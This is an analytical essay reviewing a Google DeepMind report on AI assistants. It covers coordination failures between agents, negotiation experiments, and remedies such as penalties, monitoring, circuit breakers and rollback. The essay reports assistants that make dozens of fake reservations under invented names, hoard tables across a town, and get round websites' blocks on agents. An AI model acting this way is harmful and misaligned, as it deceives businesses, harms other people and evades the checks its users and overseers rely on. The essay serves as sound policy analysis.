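People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. This weakens the hopeful reply a little further, since customers are unlikely to demand a better assistant if they can't tell that theirs is losing them money.

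In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with a baseline in which two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiated with each other, a weaker model earned 7% to 14% less as the seller and paid 1% to 2% more as the buyer. Ordinary consumers are usually buyers, so the smaller loss is more relevant to them, though 2% of a $400,000 house is $8,000. The models are now old, and some also harmed their users without being out-negotiated. One small Qwen model, for example, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases.

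Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that the more capable agent doesn't always get the better deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19% of the time, and the flagship models never did, so better models created more value for the two sides together. Within OpenAI's range, a weaker buyer also got a smaller share. But Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

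A number in the agents' instructions that set how patient each side was had much more influence on the split, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, but that instruction only concerned style. In Liang and Xu's game, both agents knew each other's patience, and a side that can wait has real bargaining power. Outside the experiment, an agent would first have to convince the other side that it could wait, which brings back the problem of credible commitment.

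It seems fairly safe to conclude that a much weaker agent will usually cost its user money. But none of these negotiation experiments measured how the same people would have done without an agent, and someone who hates haggling might gain even from a mediocre one. Rich people can already hire better lawyers, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats it as an open question whether unequal agents would be worse than existing inequality. It also argues that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

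### Costs to people outside the deal

Gabriel and colleagues also describe harms that assistants may spread thinly over people who don't use them. Assistants could produce large volumes of low-quality information, such as speculative clickbait that draws attention away from careful journalism. They could take over the work of people employed to assist others. Training and running the models also uses energy, which adds to emissions unless it comes from carbon-free sources. A single request adds almost nothing to any of these harms, so an assistant that considers only its user has no reason to avoid them. Gabriel and colleagues also list possible benefits, including better access to information, new kinds of work and household schedules that make better use of green electricity, but they don't estimate the size of the benefits or the harms.

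## The proposed remedies and how the report was received

Hughes and colleagues do not expect one measure to fix all these harms. They call the introduction of assistants a "wicked problem", meaning that nobody can work out the solution beforehand, so people have to try something, measure the result and adjust. Most of the remedies come from Chapter 14, and Bergman and colleagues add those on access in Chapter 15.

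| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on behaviour, with penalties | Defection that a law can settle | A regulator, or developers jointly |
| Assistants that learn social norms | Defection that no law settles | Researchers and developers |
| Voluntary information sharing and mediation | Congestion, failed negotiations | Users and developers |
| Monitoring of society-wide effects | Harms that tests of one assistant miss | Developers and public bodies |
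| Circuit breakers | Runaway processes | Whoever runs the market or website |
| Regulation with power to roll back an assistant | Unforeseen damage to institutions | Governments |
| Research on multi-agent effects | Coordination failures in general | Researchers, developers and funders |
| Broad access and "design for the margins" | Differential access | Developers, adopting organisations and governments |

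In Chapter 14, Hughes and colleagues don't always say who should carry out their remedies, but for some, such as circuit breakers, there is only one plausible candidate. Their proposals for penalties, circuit breakers and rollback powers are fairly concrete. For norm learning and monitoring, they set goals and leave the methods to future research.

### Penalties for developers

In the hoarding game, holding three tables instead of one gains a user one point, whatever the other assistant does. A penalty of more than one point would remove the incentive if the regulator caught every hoarder. If it caught one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed ten points. Hoarders are difficult to catch because each restaurant sees only one booking and one late cancellation. Someone would have to link a user's bookings at several restaurants.

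The penalties have to apply to developers too, since a company that limits its assistant to booking a single table may lose users to a rival that does not. The mathematician Hannah Fry raised this problem with Gabriel on Google DeepMind's podcast, in an exchange included in Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025). Fry said people will want the assistant that gives them the advantage, just as they want to buy the driverless car that will save their own life. Gabriel replied that assistants do not have to compete in a chaotic market, and that a coordinated system could work much better.

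That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Fry, because each customer would do better still by being the exception. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, are more pessimistic about voluntary restraint, although Hughes and Gabriel are among the co-authors. They think changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help if self-interested companies develop the agents independently. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its user can choose one later and cancel the rest.

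### Norms that nobody wrote down

Rules cover only the cases somebody thought of. Shannon Vallor, a University of Edinburgh philosopher who co-wrote the report, gave an example in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, an interview on the website Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2024). A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table, then makes 50 more reservations under invented names so that the room will be empty. The restaurant loses an evening's business and other people lose the chance to eat there, although the user asked for nothing wrong.

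Vallor's example is not a collective action problem, because one assistant can do the damage alone. Now that Vallor has described it, a ban on inventing customers would prevent it. But Vallor worries that assistants will pursue goals in ways their users would never have considered. If so, developers will keep finding methods they should already have banned.

Hughes and colleagues therefore want assistants to learn social norms, apply them to unfamiliar situations and keep up as the norms change. An assistant with a general norm of honesty would not make the fake bookings. Hoarding is harder to prevent, because an assistant that learns norms by observing what others do will learn to hoard in a town where everyone hoards. To avoid this, it would have to learn what people approve of, but people may disagree about hoarding or never have thought about it.

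Assistants can also learn their norms correctly and still clash. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 learned the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another learned an Indian convention of moving left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. GPT-3.5 is very old, and a current model might notice the mismatch. But more obedience would not have helped these copies, because each was already following the norm it had learned and needed a way to find out which norm applied.

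### Sharing information and taking turns

Chapter 14 also suggests that users could volunteer information, which would let networked assistants find arrangements that benefit some people and harm no one, for example in traffic.

In an invented example, 100 drivers cross town each morning. The side road always takes 40 minutes. The main road takes 20 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each car on it. If all 100 drivers take the main road, the trip takes 40 minutes and nobody gains by switching. If their assistants send 50 cars each way, the main road takes 30 minutes, so half the drivers save ten minutes and the other half still take 40.

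The drivers could share the benefit by alternating, so that each averages 35 minutes. Gabriel suggested something like this in the interview with Hendrix, which also touched on city traffic. Gabriel called for "interaction protocols", or shared rules for how agents deal with each other, to keep competition useful. Gabriel also called for structured cooperation on fair principles, perhaps by taking turns.

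But a driver whose turn it is to use the side road could take the main road anyway and get there in 30.2 minutes. If everyone reasons this way, all 100 cars end up on the main road again. Information is therefore enough to find the better arrangement, but not to make drivers stick to it. A charge on the main road worth ten minutes of a driver's time would make them stick to it, because both routes would then be equivalent to a 40-minute drive. The drivers would be better off only if they got the money back in some form, such as lower taxes.

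Hughes and colleagues also suggest that assistants could mediate, for example by helping groups agree on public investment. Mediation suits Rita and Robert's dinner better than the hoarding game, because an agreement in the game needs enforcement.

### Monitoring, pausing and rolling back

Hughes and colleagues advise scepticism about any pre-launch claim that an assistant is safe. They want its effects on society measured continuously, especially on the people most affected, including those who don't use it. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a new technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear.

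Monitoring requires knowing which bookings came from assistants and whose assistants made them. *Beyond Intelligence*, from Stanford University's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop where many participants agreed that agents should carry some form of identification. A registry could then record the agents' reputations and help establish who is liable for harm. The centre held the workshop with Google DeepMind, so it wasn't an independent review. Still, the idea addresses a real weakness, because Hughes and colleagues worry that reputation will not restrain assistants as it restrains people. Identification would also make it easier to enforce a limit of one request per person, though some privacy would be lost.

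Circuit breakers stop a runaway process by pausing it, as an automatic trading halt did during the 2010 flash crash. A booking website could likewise stop taking requests for ten minutes, but nobody can pause job applications to thousands of separate employers. Circuit breakers are also more useful against a temporary panic than a lasting incentive, because each assistant still has a reason to send extra requests when the website reopens.

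For failures that get past these measures, Hughes and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to force a developer to roll back an assistant, as aircraft makers must recall faulty products. This would work well for the fake bookings, which come from a fault in one product. With hoarding, however, every product does what its user wants, and withdrawing one would send its users to another, so the regulator would have to act against all the developers at once.

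A rollback also harms some users. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with few alternatives are likely to depend most on their agents, so they are more exposed when a service stops. Someone who uses an assistant to claim a benefit, for example, would need another way to claim it.

Hughes and colleagues also admire aviation's "just culture", in which people report mistakes openly so that others can learn from them. This can conflict with penalties, because a developer that expects a fine for each fault it reports has a reason to keep quiet. A regulator could punish deliberate cheating and be lenient about accidents that developers report promptly, but Chapter 14 doesn't discuss the conflict.

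How much trial and error is acceptable depends on what can go wrong. In the interview with Hendrix, Vallor said that people can perhaps work out the rules as they go when the stakes are low, but that waiting to see what happens would be irresponsible in hospitals, stock markets and the power grid. A town can recover from a month of hoarded restaurant tables, but a patient may not recover from missing a month of hospital appointments.

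### Access for more people

Bergman and colleagues recommend "design for the margins", a method that starts with the people who face the greatest risk and have the least protection. Developers identify those communities, study their legal and social situation, involve them from the first ideas, and then use what they learn to design for everyone else. Designers of a dating app for LGBTQ people, for example, might start with users in countries that criminalise their sexuality.

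This should help with assistants that misunderstand certain accents or make dangerous mistakes about particular groups. It does less for people who can't afford a good assistant. For them, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that governments encourage broad provision and bring assistants into education where they are proven to help. Sharp and colleagues also suggest public-good agents that fill in forms and find benefits people are entitled to. They think letting anyone download a model would not be enough, because running it still takes computing power and expertise, which richer organisations can more easily afford.

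Wider access can also worsen congestion, because more assistants could send repeat requests to the same booking website. It therefore has to come with limits on assistants' behaviour.

### Milder final recommendations

In Chapter 20, Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling recommend that developers and researchers address risks to society by prioritising research on multi-agent effects, and that policymakers explore "the full range of levers". They suggest incentives for beneficial assistants and guardrails against misuse. They leave out many of the earlier proposals, including circuit breakers and penalties for developers whose assistants cheat for their users.

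In the recommendations, the power to force a rollback becomes voluntary. The researchers also say that developers can invest in ways to disable or limit an assistant after an unforeseen form of misuse. But a user whose assistant reserves three tables for them isn't misusing it in any ordinary sense. A policymaker who read only the recommendations would learn that coordination failures need research, but might miss the argument that developers can't be relied on to restrain their assistants voluntarily.

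### Regulatory agents and equal budgets

Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini returned to the subject in August 2025 with James Evans in a *Nature* article, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. All four held posts at Google. They call for technical standards that let agents from different developers work together, industry-wide incident reporting, and certification of agents before deployment. They also raise the possibility of "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents after deployment.

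A regulatory agent might notice one assistant holding tables all over town, which no single restaurant could see. It would need data from competing businesses, and someone would still have to decide how many tables an assistant may hold. Certification might catch an assistant that makes fake bookings, but to catch hoarding, testers would have to run many assistants together, as Willis and colleagues did in their simulations.

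In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and five Google DeepMind colleagues, including Gabriel, propose a more specific remedy for unequal assistants. Every user would get the same amount of a virtual currency, which their assistant could use to bid for scarce resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by an "envy test", meaning that afterwards nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

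Suppose two users with 100 credits each want the same holiday flat. It is worth 60 credits to the first and 40 to the second, and the first wins it at auction for 50. The first user now has a flat worth 60 and 50 credits, a total of 110, and so does not envy the second user's 100 credits. The second user does not envy the first either, because the flat and 50 credits would be worth only 90 to them. The second user also has more credits left for the next auction, which works a little like taking turns.

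Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable assistant may still bid more cleverly, and that the auction leaves out people who have no assistant or don't want to use one. In practice, one person with two accounts would get two budgets. The owner of the flat will presumably want ordinary money, but if users can buy credits with money, the budgets are no longer equal.

The researchers also want to keep agent markets partly separate from the human economy, so that a crash in one does not spread to the other. They concede that no single party controls how separate the two are, so keeping them apart is another collective action problem.

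### Standards and rules for agents in 2026

Some of the technical foundations now exist. Tomašev and colleagues name two standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages. These let Rita's assistant negotiate with Robert's, but they don't determine which should give way.

The social rules are much less developed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, from July 2026, describes an arms race between websites that block agents and developers who get round the blocks. Websites have long used a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors what to leave alone, but some early AI agents ignored it. In the United States, websites can use an anti-hacking statute, their own terms of service and, occasionally, the law of trespass. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, and the preliminary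 injunction in that case points towards requiring an agent to have permission from both its user and the website.

These laws mainly concern whether agents are allowed access, and have little to do with fairness between the users of different agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes three principles that go a little further. A user who is entitled to a service should normally be able to send an agent. Agents should disclose whom they act for, and websites should disclose how they treat agents. Websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means.

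Under the third principle, a restaurant could limit each user to one request but would find it hard to justify banning agents altogether. That limit would deal with the booking lottery, but agents could still hoard tables across several restaurants. People are generally free to book at five places and cancel four, so under the first principle agents could presumably do the same for millions of users at once.

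### Press and academic reception

The press mostly reported the authors' views. Google DeepMind shared the paper first with Axios, which published *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*. The article briefly covers what happens when agents meet, and quotes Gabriel's warning that assistants which pursue their users' interests in a "competitive or chaotic manner" could cause coordination failures. It contains no outside assessment. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind researchers call for limits on AI that mimics humans* focuses on emotional attachment to human-like assistants and mentions coordination problems in one sentence.

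In *Are we ready to navigate the complex ethics of advanced AI assistants?*, Andrew Maynard, who writes the newsletter *The Future of Being Human*, ranked the report by Gabriel and colleagues among the most comprehensive and thoughtful papers on developing transformative AI responsibly. His praise was for the report as a whole. On 21 April 2024, a user posted a link to the report on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, but the post had no comments eighteen months later.

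In February 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published lists of AI risks, featured the work of Gabriel and colleagues. Its entry puts coordination problems first among seven risks to society, but it only summarizes the argument and does not test it. Fry, the host of Google DeepMind's own podcast, raised a more serious challenge than anything in these responses by asking which assistant people will buy.

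Researchers have taken the ideas further, but the main follow-up papers share authors with the original. Hughes and Gabriel helped write the study by Hammond and colleagues, and Gabriel also co-wrote the papers on virtual economies and agentic inequality. These papers add examples, experiments and possible remedies, but they are weaker evidence that the argument has persuaded anyone who didn't already accept it.

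Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, reviews complaints that ethicists who write about future AI amplify marketing hype, neglect present harms and make poor predictions. The complaint about hype has some force against this report, because Google sells AI assistants. Less than a month after the report came out, according to Hendrix, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai described assistants as core to the company's vision. The Google Workspace article with Fry's interview opens by listing Google products that can act for users.

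A report that calls assistants potentially transformative is good publicity for them, but Chapter 14 also argues for penalties and recall powers that would apply to Google. Rules for every developer could suit the company, since they would stop a less scrupulous rival from winning its customers, but that doesn't make them a bad idea.

Lazar, whom Gabriel and colleagues thank for feedback on the report, defends looking ahead if ethicists stay close to existing technology and ask what makes an outcome more likely, instead of forecasting how everything will turn out. Most of Chapter 14 meets that standard. An exception is the prediction that the fastest assistants will win commitment races. Whether they do depends on how people react, since Robert, for example, might stop making dinner plans through Rita's assistant.

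Lazar also argues that early warnings about biased algorithms helped keep the harm below what people had feared. If the same happens with assistants, it will be hard to tell whether Hughes and colleagues exaggerated the danger or helped prevent it.
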